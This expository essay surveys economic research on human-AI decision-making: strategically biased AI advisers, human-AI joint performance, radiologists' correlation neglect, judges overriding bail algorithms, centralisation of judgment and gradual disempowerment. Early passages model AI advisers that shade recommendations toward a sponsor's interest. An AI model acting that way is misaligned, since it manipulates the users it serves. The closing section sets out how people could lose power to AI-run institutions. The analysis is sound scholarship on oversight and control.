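The lending manager's simplest defence is to be able to check applicants herself. Suppose a check costs 0.1 and shows whether an applicant is good. If only half of the recommended applicants are good, a check saves her 0.5 on average, so she checks them all and approves only the good ones. To avoid this, the supplier has to ensure that at least 90 per cent of the applicants it recommends are good. It then recommends only about 33 of every 100 applicants, and the manager gains 0.27 per applicant instead of nothing. She never has to check anyone, as long as the supplier believes she would. She could get the same result by committing to a 90 per cent standard, but she would then have to refuse groups of applicants she would rather approve.

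A second opinion helps less if the adviser can predict it. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) models a client who combines her own estimate with an adviser's recommendation and sometimes a personal AI's. Suppose she values a house at 100 and trusts all three sources equally, and the adviser wants her to settle on 130. If she doesn't consult the AI, the adviser recommends 160 and she averages the two to get 130. If she always consults it and it recommends 100, the adviser recommends 190 and she still ends up at 130.

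The adviser can't do this perfectly if it doesn't know whether she will consult the AI. If there is a one-half chance that she will, and the adviser wants to minimise its squared error, it recommends about 169. She then settles on 135 without the AI and 123 with it. This model assumes a naive client, who treats the adviser's recommendation as an honest estimate. A client who knew the adviser's aim would discount the recommendation as well.

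Rival advisers can protect users even if none of them fully shares the user's aims. Collina and colleagues imagine a doctor consulting AI systems sponsored by different drug companies. Each system is built to help patients recover but also to favour its sponsor's drug. If every relevant company has a system, these biases cancel out, and the systems' average aim matches the doctor's. If the doctor still chose worse treatments than she would with full information, the systems' average payoff would also be lower, so at least one of them could do better by telling her everything. In equilibrium, she therefore learns which treatment is best, provided that a single well-informed system could have told her.

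The protection depends on the user's aims being close to some weighted average of the advisers' aims. If every company prefers branded drugs to generics, no weighted average removes that bias, and adding more companies with the same preference doesn't help. The protection also doesn't cover advisers that care only about their own fees, because no combination of those fees reflects whether an applicant or a treatment is good.

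Collina and colleagues tested the condition by generating 100 variations of a prompt and having a language model judge 1,000 ethical scenarios with each. A weighted combination of the judgments matched the original prompt's judgments substantially better than any single variation did. The test was favourable because all the variations were rewordings of the original prompt. But the researchers found a similar pattern when they compared several language models with people's answers to opinion surveys. These results show that a good combination exists, but a user would still need to find it herself or benefit from it through competition.

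In another version of their model, the user evaluates all the AI systems and then uses only the best one, which gives each supplier a reason to serve her well. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026) extends the approach to many users with different aims and finds that suppliers who can tailor their systems to each user have to provide full information to win that user's business. Both results require users to be able to tell which system serves them best, which is hard when a system's main advantage is that it knows more than they do.

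A firm could also insist on the right to inspect the system. In the lending example, inspecting the rule behind the recommendations wouldn't help, because the manager already knows it. She needs the information that the rule discards, such as a separate score for each applicant. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026) proposes a related approach, in which an algorithm points out true features of a case and leaves the prediction to the person. The paper suggests, only as an extension of its model, that this may work reasonably well when the two sides don't fully trust each other. Whoever chooses the features could still leave out the most important ones.

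The right to retrain a model lets a firm change what the model recommends, not just find out how it behaves. Park's experiments exclude firms that run and train their own models, because the limits he describes come from the vendor. He recommends that firms that depend on a vendor test models on their own kinds of decisions before buying, and negotiate contractual rights over how the vendor trains the models. He also recommends repeating the tests after every update, because an update can change a model's priorities even if the firm has changed nothing.

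## How people use machine predictions in practice

Courts, hospitals and employers that use predictive algorithms often let a person make the final decision, either following the prediction or overriding it. In the economic models, an override adds value because the person has information about payoffs that the machine lacks. Real overrides also have other causes. A judge may know a fact about a defendant that the algorithm lacks (private information about the state), she may value the outcomes differently (judgment in the models' sense), or she may be wrong. Many studies measure how often people follow machine advice and how good the resulting decisions are, but few can distinguish between these three causes.

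### What the measurements can show

The simplest measure is the agreement rate, the share of final decisions that match the machine's recommendation. A high rate does not by itself show that the person has lost control. If a doctor and a machine each get 90 per cent of yes-or-no cases right and make their errors independently, they will agree in 82 per cent of cases even if the doctor never sees the machine's answers.

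Careful supervision can also look like deference. In the earlier example of the inattention model, a person monitored half of all decisions but overrode the machine in only 4.5 per cent of the total. If she had stopped monitoring, the agreement rate would have risen only from 95.5 to 100 per cent, even though she would have lost all control over the decisions.

A person's control over a decision depends on what they would have decided if the machine had recommended something else. Researchers can approximate this by recording the person's decision before and after the advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) uses this design to compare people at the United States Military Academy with the general public. Each participant classifies aircraft in ten scenarios and may change an answer after seeing advice. The experiment varies whether the adviser is an AI or a human analyst, whether the adviser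 is confident and whether the advice is right.

Testing people with wrong advice as well as right advice helps distinguish blind deference from judgment. Suppose half the advice is wrong. Someone who switches to the adviser's answer 40 per cent of the time, whether it is right or wrong, changes her answers as often as someone who switches 60 per cent of the time when it is right and 20 per cent when it is wrong, but only the second person is using her own judgment.

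A comparison with a human analyst matters too, because people may defer to advice in general and not to machines in particular. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment on how people revise their beliefs after AI recommendations, reproduces data that Vodrahalli and colleagues published in 2022. Participants in the 2022 study responded similarly to advice labelled human and advice labelled AI. But real human advisers would often have given different advice, not just the same advice under a different label, because human and AI judgments were only weakly correlated in the 2026 experiment.

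Two further measures assess decision quality. Override accuracy is how the results of rejecting the machine's advice compare with what would have happened if people had followed it. Joint performance is how well the person and machine do together compared with each alone. A firm that must keep a person in charge needs to know only whether the machine improves that person's decisions, but a firm that is free to choose should compare the pair with whichever does better alone.

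### Joint performance

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pools 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It reports each difference between two average scores as Hedges' g, which is the difference divided by the standard deviation of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

| Person and AI together, compared with | Effect (g) | 95% confidence interval |
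|---|---|---|
| The person alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The better of the two, where that was the person | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The better of the two, where that was the AI | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| The better of the two, in decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The better of the two, in creative tasks | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

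People did better with AI advice than without it, but on average the person and the AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. Results varied widely between experiments, and much of the variation depended on whether the person or the AI did better alone. One group of researchers used the same design, the same kind of participants and an equally accurate AI for two tasks. In classifying birds, people alone were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 90 per cent. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 69 per cent.

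If participants had chosen at random between their own answer and the AI's, they would have been right 77 per cent of the time on the birds and 64 per cent on the reviews. They did better than that in both tasks, but on the reviews they would have done better still by always following the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust their own answers.

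These results are weaker evidence about human judgment than they seem. A hotel review is either fake or genuine, and the experimenter has already decided how much each error counts, so participants don't have to work out the payoffs. They are only trying to improve a prediction, a task the Toronto models assign to the machine. The losses where the AI was stronger are consistent with that division of labour. They also show that it is hard to carry out, because a person with the final say can change the prediction as well as decide how to act on it.

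The experiments mostly predate the wide use of language models, and only 34 of the results concern creative tasks. The earlier study of customer-support workers looks at a language model at work, but it compares workers with and without the AI assistant, so it cannot show whether workers using the assistant did better than it would have done alone.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Nikhil Agarwal, an MIT economist (not the Ajay Agrawal of the Toronto models), and his colleagues ran an experiment that separates beliefs from values. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from a pool of 324 past patients. The researchers varied whether the radiologists also saw an AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. Some radiologists read the same X-ray with and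 without the AI. The researchers measured accuracy against the averaged opinion of five specialists, because many chest conditions have no definitive test.

For each condition, radiologists gave both a probability and a recommendation about treatment or follow-up. The researchers could use these answers to infer how each radiologist weighed false alarms against missed conditions. The median radiologist treated a false alarm as half as bad as a missed condition, which implies recommending follow-up when the probability is above one third. Any disagreement with the AI about the probability itself then comes from information or error, not from values.

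The AI alone was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists. Seeing the AI's probabilities reduced the average gap between the radiologists' estimates and the AI's by 18.3 per cent, but did not make the radiologists more accurate on average. Seeing the clinical history did improve their accuracy, reducing their average deviation from the specialists' verdict by 4 per cent. The radiologists could therefore use information that the AI lacked, but they combined it badly with the AI's probabilities.

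The radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight compared with their own. They also treated it as independent of their own, although both came largely from the same X-ray. This error is a form of correlation neglect, in which people count overlapping evidence as if it were separate.

Suppose 10 per cent of patients have a condition, so the odds are 1 to 9, and a shadow on the X-ray triples the odds. A radiologist who sees the shadow estimates a probability of 25 per cent. An AI working from the same shadow also reports 25 per cent. Its report adds no new evidence, so her estimate should stay at 25 per cent. If she treats the report as separate evidence, she triples the odds again and reaches 50 per cent.

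The researchers' best-fitting model of what radiologists actually did is

log(odds with the AI) = 0.26 × log(AI factor) + 0.88 × log(own odds),

where the AI factor is the number by which the AI's report, taken alone, would multiply the odds. With these weights, the radiologist in the example moves from 25 to about 34 per cent. That is just past the cut-off of one third, so she recommends a follow-up that she would not have recommended without the AI. But if the AI had found separate evidence that tripled the odds, the right answer would have been 50 per cent, and 34 would be far too low. The same response is an overreaction when the evidence overlaps and an underreaction when it doesn't.

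Correlation neglect can also lead people to revise their estimates in the wrong direction. An AI probability of 15 per cent seems like bad news when only 10 per cent of patients have the condition. But if the AI usually reports 25 per cent for shadows like the one the radiologist has seen, 15 per cent should lower her estimate. The researchers estimate that this neglect led radiologists to revise in the wrong direction in 22.5 per cent of assessments, and in these the AI increased their average deviation from the specialists' verdict by 0.042. The deviation fell by 0.095 in another 25.1 per cent, where they moved in the right direction but not too far, and rose by 0.032 in the rest. Weighted by frequency, these changes almost cancel out.

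The AI's effect varied a good deal between radiologists, and 48 per cent of them improved on average with it. Neither experience nor accuracy without the AI reliably predicted who would benefit. Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2026 analysis by Daniel Martin in which radiologists with a better sense of their own accuracy gained more.

The experiment has two limits as a test of judgment. It estimates one trade-off between errors for each radiologist and condition, so it cannot account for a radiologist recommending against follow-up because a patient is too frail to benefit. It also counts a radiologist as mistaken if they were right when most of the specialists were wrong, although the main results held under several other ways of defining the correct answer.

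### When human and AI errors combine well

Correlation neglect does more harm when the person and the machine have more information in common. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, analyse this using the overlap, the share of the AI's information that the person already has.

A simple example gives much the same results as their model. Suppose a person averages 40 equally reliable measurements of some quantity. An AI does the same with its own set, which includes some of hers. She combines the two averages as if the sets did not overlap. The table shows how many separate measurements would give the same accuracy as her combined estimate.

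| Measurements the AI has | Person alone | AI alone | Together, if a quarter of the AI's overlap | Together, if three quarters overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 40 | 12 | 46.6 | 38.6 |
| 32 | 40 | 32 | 58.9 | 43.2 |
| 52 | 40 | 52 | 71.7 | 49.8 |

When the person already has only a small share of the AI's measurements, every version of the AI helps her. When she already has three quarters of them, the weakest AI makes her do worse than she would alone, even though the rest are new to her. The middle version helps her, and the strongest does better without her. If she already had all of the AI's measurements, she would do better alone until the AI had as many as she does, and after that the AI would do better alone.

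Amin and colleagues conclude that automation eventually becomes the better choice if AI keeps improving while people don't get better at using it. In the last row of the table, a person who counted each measurement once would have the equivalent of 53 measurements, slightly more than the AI's 52. She could still improve a little on the AI's prediction, but she loses that advantage when she double counts.

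Even someone who understands the overlap may have little use for an AI if she doesn't know how accurate it is. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, consider a forecaster who can easily compare an AI's answers with her own but has few chances to compare them with the truth. She wants a way of using the AI that improves her forecasts at every plausible level of AI accuracy.

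Their answer uses covariance, which measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. Let δ be the lowest plausible covariance between the AI's estimates and the truth, and γ the highest plausible covariance between the AI's errors and hers. Let N be the share of the variation in her own estimates that is noise. Adding some multiple of the AI's estimate to her own is guaranteed to help only if

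γ < δN.

The guaranteed reduction in her average squared error is then at most (δN − γ)² divided by the variance of the AI's estimates. Suppose that variance is 1, δ is 0.4, N is 0.5, and her average squared error without the AI is 0.5. If her errors are unrelated to the AI's, so that γ is 0, the AI is guaranteed to reduce her squared error by up to 0.04, or 8 per cent. If γ is 0.1, this falls to 2 per cent, and if γ is 0.2 or more, no gain is certain. A more skilled forecaster must share less error with the AI to be certain of a gain. If her N is 0.2, for example, γ must be below 0.08.

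Byun and Wilder then compared people's errors with those of language models on forecasting and social-science benchmarks. The errors were positively correlated, so these models fall in the difficult range. Asking a model to concentrate on factors that people may have missed reduced the correlation but did not consistently remove it. A person who ignores such a model may therefore be making a reasonable choice rather than showing prejudice against machines. If she knew exactly how the model's estimates relate to the truth and to her own, she could use any new information they contained. Records of the model's accuracy on her own kind of problem would therefore help her more than a general assurance that it is accurate, at least until the supplier replaces the model.

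### Judges and managers who overrule the machine

Field data don't include the decision-maker's own probability estimates, so it is harder to separate her values from her skill. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city, where an algorithm scores each defendant's risk of pretrial misconduct (failing to appear in court or being arrested for a new crime) and recommends release or detention.

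Suppose the algorithm recommends releasing 70 of 100 defendants and a judge releases 80. The researchers compare her decisions with a version of the algorithm that releases the 80 defendants with the lowest risk scores. If she overrides the algorithm only because she is more lenient, she will release the same 80 people, and the misconduct rate will be the same. If her rate is higher, she has picked the wrong people. The comparison removes the effect of one difference in values, the judge's general strictness, but still reflects how well she tells defendants apart.

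As in the earlier bail study, the researchers cannot observe what detained defendants would have done if released, so they rely on lenient and strict judges receiving similar cases. They extrapolate from the misconduct rates of defendants released by judges with different release rates to the defendants a particular judge detained.

Judges' overrides of the algorithm raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15 per cent. At the same release rate, 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm and the other 10 per cent did better. Nearly 70 per cent of the judges would have done better by choosing their overrides at random.

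To find out why, Angelova and colleagues trained an algorithm to imitate the judges' release decisions using only the recorded facts. The skilled judges outperformed their imitations, which suggests that they used relevant information that wasn't in the records. The less skilled judges did worse than theirs, so whatever else they considered mostly added noise. The less skilled judges were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had committed a serious violent offence while on release. This shift did not detectably change misconduct rates, so it looks like error rather than a response to new information.

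In a survey, the skilled judges attached more importance to mental health, substance abuse and defendants' financial resources, while the other judges attached more importance to demographic factors such as race. The skilled judges were also much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

The study is less able to rule out differences in values other than strictness. Omitted payoffs, which also complicated the earlier bail study, can make a judge seem unskilled. Under the law in this city, judges are supposed to consider only the risk of misconduct. The results were similar when the researchers counted only violent crime, weighted offences by their social cost, or looked separately at defendants of different races, ages and education levels. Values that the law permits therefore probably don't explain most of the bad overrides, but a judge's unrecorded sympathies could explain some.

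Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, found a similar pattern among managers. They studied 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service workers at different times in different places. An earlier version of the paper covers 131 locations and reports that the test lengthened the time new workers stayed in the job by about 15 per cent. Among managers choosing from similar applicants, those who overruled the test more often hired people who left sooner.

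A manager might knowingly accept shorter tenure from hires in return for better work. Hoffman and colleagues tested this at the firms that recorded output per hour and concluded that such a trade was unlikely to explain the results. But their design is better at distinguishing superior information from other reasons for an override than at distinguishing mistakes from a manager's private preferences. A manager who hires people whose company she enjoys is exercising judgment in the models' sense, because she is acting on her own payoffs, but the firm would prefer that she act on its payoffs. Showing that an override reflects someone's values therefore doesn't justify it unless those are the values the decision is supposed to serve.

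Angelova and colleagues summarise evidence from medicine, which is also divided. Jason Abaluck and colleagues found that most departures from guidelines for treating atrial fibrillation had no measurable medical justification. Amy Finkelstein and colleagues found that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other patients, perhaps because they know more. People may depart from a rule out of ignorance or because of expertise, and we cannot tell which from the rate of departures alone.

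Records from AI agents also don't separate corrections of mistakes from changes to a task's goal. OpenAI reported that people had to intervene in more than half of its research agent's longer successful tasks, but not how many interventions were of each kind.

### Probabilities, recommendations and divided caseloads

A system can show people a probability, recommend an action, or decide some cases itself and leave the rest to them. In theory, a probability should be the best kind of advice, because it leaves the person to weigh the payoffs. In practice, adding information to the machine's output has had little effect. Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence significantly changed how well people and AI performed together. In some of the experiments that Amin and colleagues review, explanations increased people's overreliance on the AI.

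An algorithm's recommendations affect decisions independently of the prediction behind them. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* uses a natural experiment in which bail judges received an algorithm's recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in marginal cases. Albright argues that the recommendations reduced judges' liability for mistakes, since a judge who follows official advice can share the blame if a defendant reoffends.

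For example, suppose a judge's loss is 1 if she detains a defendant who would have behaved and 9, mostly from public criticism, if she releases one who reoffends. By the same formula as the bank's cut-off, she releases anyone whose risk is below 1/(1 + 9), or 10 per cent. If a recommendation to release reduces the criticism so that the second loss falls to 4, her cut-off rises to 20 per cent. She now also releases defendants with risks between 10 and 20 per cent, although her view of their risk has not changed.

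Such a change happens because the recommendation has altered the judge's payoffs, which the framework treats as the human contribution, not because the judge has new information or has reasoned badly. Whoever designs the recommendation therefore influences both the prediction and the payoffs, even if the judge can overrule it without a formal penalty. If public criticism had made judges stricter than the law intends, a recommendation that protects them from it could still bring their decisions closer to the law.

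The radiology experiment gives the most detailed evidence on how to divide cases between people and AI. For each level of the AI's predicted probability, Agarwal and colleagues calculated whether the AI alone, a radiologist alone or a radiologist with the AI would give the best result after counting the cost of the radiologist's time. For airspace opacity, one of the two main conditions studied, the AI should decide almost every case if a missed diagnosis costs less than $100. If a missed diagnosis is costly enough, radiologists should be involved in 51 per cent of cases, and in most of those they should not see the AI's prediction. Compared with having radiologists read every case unaided, the most accurate division would reduce diagnostic losses and save $4.90 of the roughly $10 that each reading costs.

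Xu also found that withholding a prediction can improve decisions, but there the reason was that the employee's values differed from the organisation's. The radiologists, by contrast, had trouble combining evidence. If they had combined it correctly, the best plan would have given them the AI's prediction in many more cases.

The results for the divided system were calculated from experimental data, and nobody in the experiment worked under it. Radiologists might read cases differently if they knew they were receiving only those that were difficult for the AI. Direct tests of similar arrangements are rare. Only three of the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed assigned separate parts of a task to people and AI in advance. Their average effect was 0.22 compared with the better of the two alone, but the confidence interval, from −0.42 to 0.87, is too wide to show whether dividing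 the task improves or worsens performance.

Dividing cases between AI and radiologists also changes where judgment enters the decision. The division depends on the figure assigned to the harm of a missed diagnosis, so whoever sets that figure decides how many patients a radiologist will see. For patients the AI handles alone, the judgment is encoded in that figure, and no one considers whether the individual patient would gain or lose from further tests.

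Another design would ask the radiologist for her own probability first and have software combine it with the AI's. In the experiment's data, the best combination was more accurate than 86 per cent of the radiologists, while the AI alone was more accurate than 78 per cent. This design would remove the double counting and leave the final decision, where payoffs matter, to a person. Agarwal and colleagues warn that people might misreport their estimates if they knew how the software would use them. For example, a radiologist who wanted a follow-up could report 60 per cent when she believed 40.

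### Whether people stop paying attention

In the inattention model, people stop monitoring the decisions in which their judgment adds least and follow the machine's prediction in those cases. The radiologists showed little sign of this. They read X-rays about 4 per cent more slowly with the AI than without it, even though most were paid by the case. They also gave much more weight to their own evidence than to the AI's. The judges had used their algorithm in real cases for years and still often overrode it, both for defendants with low scores and for those with high scores.

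In both settings people had real authority, at least in the cases where they departed from the machine, and many used it badly. The model rules this out by assuming that a person who monitors a decision may miss a hidden cost but never imagines one. In the earlier example where a surprise is worth 8, a person who notices 90 per cent of hidden costs adds 0.36 to the average payoff. If she also mistakenly vetoes 15 per cent of the sound recommendations, she loses the same amount. For most of the judges, the losses from mistaken overrides exceeded the gains, at least in terms of misconduct, and they would have done better by paying less attention.

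The evidence doesn't refute the model's prediction about where people direct their attention, because that prediction concerns people who are responsible for many kinds of decision and learn over time which of them a machine handles well. The radiologists were reading one kind of image, in an experiment, with an AI they had just started using. Bail judges decide one kind of question and can expect public criticism if they get it wrong. A direct test would plant known errors among a machine's recommendations, vary how many kinds of decision each person has to monitor, and record which errors people stop catching.

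## Whether those who hold judgment also hold power

When a person stops checking a machine's recommendations, the people who chose what it predicts and what should happen at each score still influence the decision. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb based their second book for managers, *Power and Prediction* (2022), on this point, arguing that machines hold no power and that AI moves power from some people to others. A competing argument, known as gradual disempowerment, is that people as a whole can lose power even if no machine seizes it and everyone keeps their job title and legal rights.

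### Whose judgment the machine applies

According to *Power and Prediction book summary*, a reader's chapter-by-chapter account, the same person used to make both the prediction and the judgment. Once a machine makes the prediction, the judgment can come from someone else, who may have supplied it months earlier in another city. The machine only combines its prediction with this already encoded judgment, though it seems to be making the decision. Power moves to whoever supplied the judgment or owns the system that contains it.

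Power here means economic power, which people have when they control something scarce relative to demand. In his interview with the Technology Policy Institute, Agrawal gave the example of London taxi drivers, who spend three years learning the city's streets. A visitor with a navigation app can now find a route as well as they can. He said that about 200,000 people drove taxis or limousines professionally before Uber, and that three to four million drove for Uber by 2024. The taxi drivers still have their knowledge and their right to choose a route, but that knowledge is no longer scarce. In the models' terms, they lost a prediction task. A person who still judges well can lose power in a similar way if the system uses someone else's judgment.

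Agrawal also said in the interview that "Only people have judgment". A year later he and his co-authors wrote that generative AI provides aspects of it, so the claim is hard to defend as stated. The argument about power needs only the weaker claim that people shape the judgment AI provides. If a language model weighs a customer's goodwill against the cost of a refund, people at the company that trained it influenced how it weighs them, and people at the firm that uses it chose that model over others. Goldfarb made this case on Justified Posteriors. He said that a firm that picks a vendor delegates its view of what matters to that vendor, and that in the extreme case a few model builders have "extraordinary power" because AI scales their judgment. He added that some set of humans remains responsible. But people can be responsible for a result they can no longer change.

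In *The Authority Resolution Framework*, Shariff (2026) proposes that leverage in a firm using AI agents moves to whoever controls an agent's objective and the limits on what it may do. Nobody has tested the framework, but the idea is plausible, because an engineer who decides which accounts an agent can reach may affect its decisions more than the manager who wrote its instructions.

### From the branch to head office

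Lending shows how the transfer can happen. Suppose a bank has 400 branches, half in cities and half in small towns, and an officer at each branch decides on loans to local firms. A default costs the bank 45. A repaid loan earns 5 in a city and 15 in a small town, because the small-town firm and its suppliers then keep their deposits at the branch. By the same reasoning as for card payments, officers should lend when the risk of default is below 5/(5 + 45), or 10 per cent, in a city, and below 15/(15 + 45), or 25 per cent, in a town. The officers know roughly what each customer is worth, though they have never written it down. They are worse at estimating risk.

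Suppose the head office of a bank with 400 branches gives its loan officers a scoring model. The officers now predict less but still decide, and they may even gain from the change, because a good prediction makes their knowledge of customers more useful. Head office then notices that officers who see the same score reach different decisions, so it sets one cut-off for the whole bank and lets officers depart from it if they give a reason. Few do, because an officer who makes an exception has to explain any default that follows. Finally, head office abolishes the exceptions. Branch staff now collect documents, and a credit committee of perhaps five people determines which loans all 400 branches approve by setting the cut-off.

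Suppose that in either kind of place, 60 of every 100 applicants have a 5 per cent risk of default, 30 have a 15 per cent risk and 10 have a 30 per cent risk. The table shows the bank's expected profit.

| Who sets the cut-off | 100 city applicants | 100 town applicants | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee, 10% everywhere | 150 | 720 | 870 |
| Committee, 25% everywhere | 75 | 900 | 975 |
| Officers, 10% in cities and 25% in towns | 150 | 900 | 1,050 |

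Local cut-offs earn the most, but the committee may still be right to impose a single cut-off. If officers' time, favouritism and inconsistency cost the bank more than 75 for these 200 applicants, a uniform 25 per cent is better. The greater danger is that the committee chooses 10 per cent. Its loan records show every repaid loan earning 5, because the deposits appear in a different set of accounts, and the officers who knew that loans bring in deposits no longer have a say. The committee is unlikely to discover the mistake later, because town firms with a 15 per cent risk get no loans and so bring in no deposits that anyone could trace back to lending.

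The committee and the supplier of the scoring model gain power, while the officers lose power and probably some of their pay. An applicant with a good score gains if the local officer disliked her for reasons unrelated to her business, while town firms with middling scores lose. The bank could analyse its deposits and give small towns their own cut-off, which would recover much of the lost profit. But that cut-off would reflect the officers' knowledge as it stood when they stopped deciding. If a large employer later planned to leave one of the towns, a resident officer might have heard about it months before it showed up in the bank's data.

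How much of this kind of knowledge loan officers have is an empirical question. In the randomised car-loan study by Jansen and colleagues, the algorithm's advantage over human underwriters came from complex and risky loans, where local knowledge might seem most useful. However, car buyers rarely bring a lender deposits from many other people in their town, so the result may not apply to borrowers who do. *Power and Prediction* gives the example of credit card networks, which let a few companies make a judgment that many separate merchants could have made.

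### One judgment against dispersed knowledge

The main economic argument for centralising judgment is that one careful decision can serve many cases. If the committee spends $200,000 working out what small-business customers are worth and the bank receives 100,000 applications a year, the study costs $2 per application. An officer paid $40 an hour who spends half an hour thinking about each application costs $20 per application.

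When all branches share one judgment, they also share its mistakes. Suppose each officer has a one-in-ten chance of badly misjudging some trade, such as boat repair. About 40 of the 400 branches will then wrongly refuse boat repairers, who can try the next town. If a committee with the same one-in-ten chance of error decides for every branch, it will probably judge the trade correctly, but if it doesn't, every branch will refuse them.

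Friedrich Hayek gave the classic argument against central decisions in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), a reply to economists who thought that a planning board with enough information could direct an economy. He argued that much of what the board would need to know concerns "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as which lorry is about to make a journey half empty. People can't collect all such knowledge and send it to the board in time, so the person on the spot should decide. Brynjolfsson and Benzell (2018), in *The Centralization of Information and Authority in the Digital Economy*, warned that information technology was weakening this constraint, and that centralised information makes it easier to centralise authority.

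Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) model the dispute in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*. A headquarters and two local managers each make an effort that no contract can specify, such as a café manager learning her neighbourhood's tastes. They later bargain over the proceeds, and what each receives depends on what they could have produced alone or with fewer partners. A manager who owns her café could run it by herself, which gives her a reason to work hard. If headquarters owns both cafés, she loses that option, but headquarters can coordinate the two and make her effort more valuable.

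Let λ be the factor by which coordination multiplies the value of her effort, and α the share of the uncoordinated value that she could realise without headquarters. (Neither is related to the λ and α of the earlier models.) Leaving out what is the same in both cases, her incentive is λ/6 under central ownership and 1/6 + α/2 under local ownership. The fractions come from averaging over every order in which the three parties could join the business. She joins before headquarters in half of the orders, and between headquarters and the other manager in a sixth. Central ownership therefore gives her the stronger incentive when

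λ > 1 + 3α.

If she could realise a fifth of the value alone, coordination has to increase the value of her effort by more than 60 per cent. Headquarters also works harder when it owns the cafés, so central ownership may be better even if the increase is smaller.

The condition applies only if headquarters can acquire what the managers know. As long as that knowledge stays in their heads, a café is worthless without its manager, and owning both cafés gives headquarters no extra reason to invest. Central ownership then only weakens the managers' incentives, so local ownership is better however large λ is. This is Hayek's conclusion. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that AI undermines it by turning local knowledge into records and model parameters that a firm can move.

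AI also increases how much a headquarters can process. With N managers and the capacity to coordinate only K of them, the condition becomes

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

With 100 branches and an α of 0.2, a headquarters that can keep track of half the branches needs a λ above 2.4. If AI lets it keep track of all 100, λ only has to be above 1.2.

The model treats local knowledge mostly as something headquarters can acquire once, but the circumstances Hayek described keep changing. The managers in the model keep learning because they stay in the business and share the proceeds. If AI made them unnecessary, as it did the bank's officers, nobody in the town would have a reason to find out what had changed. In a 2023 Khaleej Times column, *Would AI enabled communism work*, the economist Daron Acemoglu quotes Hayek's remark that such knowledge "by its nature cannot enter into statistics".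 This implies that even a very powerful language model could not use it. That seems too strong for the value of a town's deposits, which a bank can count if it thinks to, but it is more convincing for a rumour about an employer's plans.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig find striking evidence of centralisation, though most of it is old. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies ran its shops with an expert system that determined when staff mixed dough and handed out free samples. Its co-founder Debbi Fields said, "We have removed the decision-making process from the store level." Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and central managers chose what each store would stock. The four largest American retailers' share of sales grew from under 15 per cent in the 1970s to over 40 per cent.

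The two companies are good examples of judgment moving to headquarters. The market shares are weaker evidence, because a dominant chain could still leave many decisions to its store managers, and retailers grow for many reasons besides computing. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig leave it to later research to test whether firms that adopt AI centralise their decisions.

Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, replies that knowledge could also flow outwards. A franchise's headquarters has tacit knowledge of marketing and supply chains, while a manual already covers much of the local work. With AI, a restaurant owner could forecast demand and manage stock without belonging to a chain. Goldfarb cites an experiment in which individuals with AI matched teams without it on an innovation challenge, and a survey in which 40 per cent of American adults under 65 were using generative AI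 by late 2024. He sees no specific reason in Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's account why more powerful systems would spread less widely.

Both sides cite the one-person, billion-dollar company as support. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig see one person deciding what a whole management used to decide, while Goldfarb sees one person able to compete with a large corporation. Which description is right depends on how many such companies there are. If a thousand of them replaced a thousand large firms, far fewer people would make decisions, but a million of them might leave more people making decisions than before.

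Both can happen at once, as in Goldfarb's example of online marketplaces. Thousands of sellers on Amazon choose their own products and prices, but Amazon decides how to rank them in its search results. Similarly, AI might let a small lender compete with the 400-branch bank while depending on the same vendor for its scores. More people would then make lending decisions, but fewer might choose what counts as a good borrower.

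### Power that comes from being needed

Jan Kulveit and colleagues make the opposing argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because people direct them, for instance by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because they need people to function. Firms need workers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, all of whom can refuse to cooperate. As AI takes over their work, institutions can neglect them with fewer consequences. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), Chin, Chiodo and colleagues quote the feared result, in which humans are "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes".

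The bank is a small example of this. Suppose that during a drought head office orders its branches to call in farmers' loans early. Many of the officers live among the farmers, so they delay, make exceptions and complain. They have no right to refuse, but the bank can't easily dismiss 200 of them at once. An automated system would send the letters the same afternoon, and the officers' power would pass to the committee, as Agrawal and colleagues would expect. Both arguments imply that the officers lose this power, but they differ on whether the committee can keep it.

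The same reasoning applies to a government's tax revenue. If 70 per cent of it comes from wages, a general strike soon leaves the government short of money. If only 10 per cent does and automated firms pay the rest, the government can wait for the strikers to give up, even though they have the same votes and the same right to strike. Similarly, many states that live on oil revenue give their citizens little say, but Norway became rich from oil and remained a democracy, so the outcome also depends on the institutions a country has beforehand.

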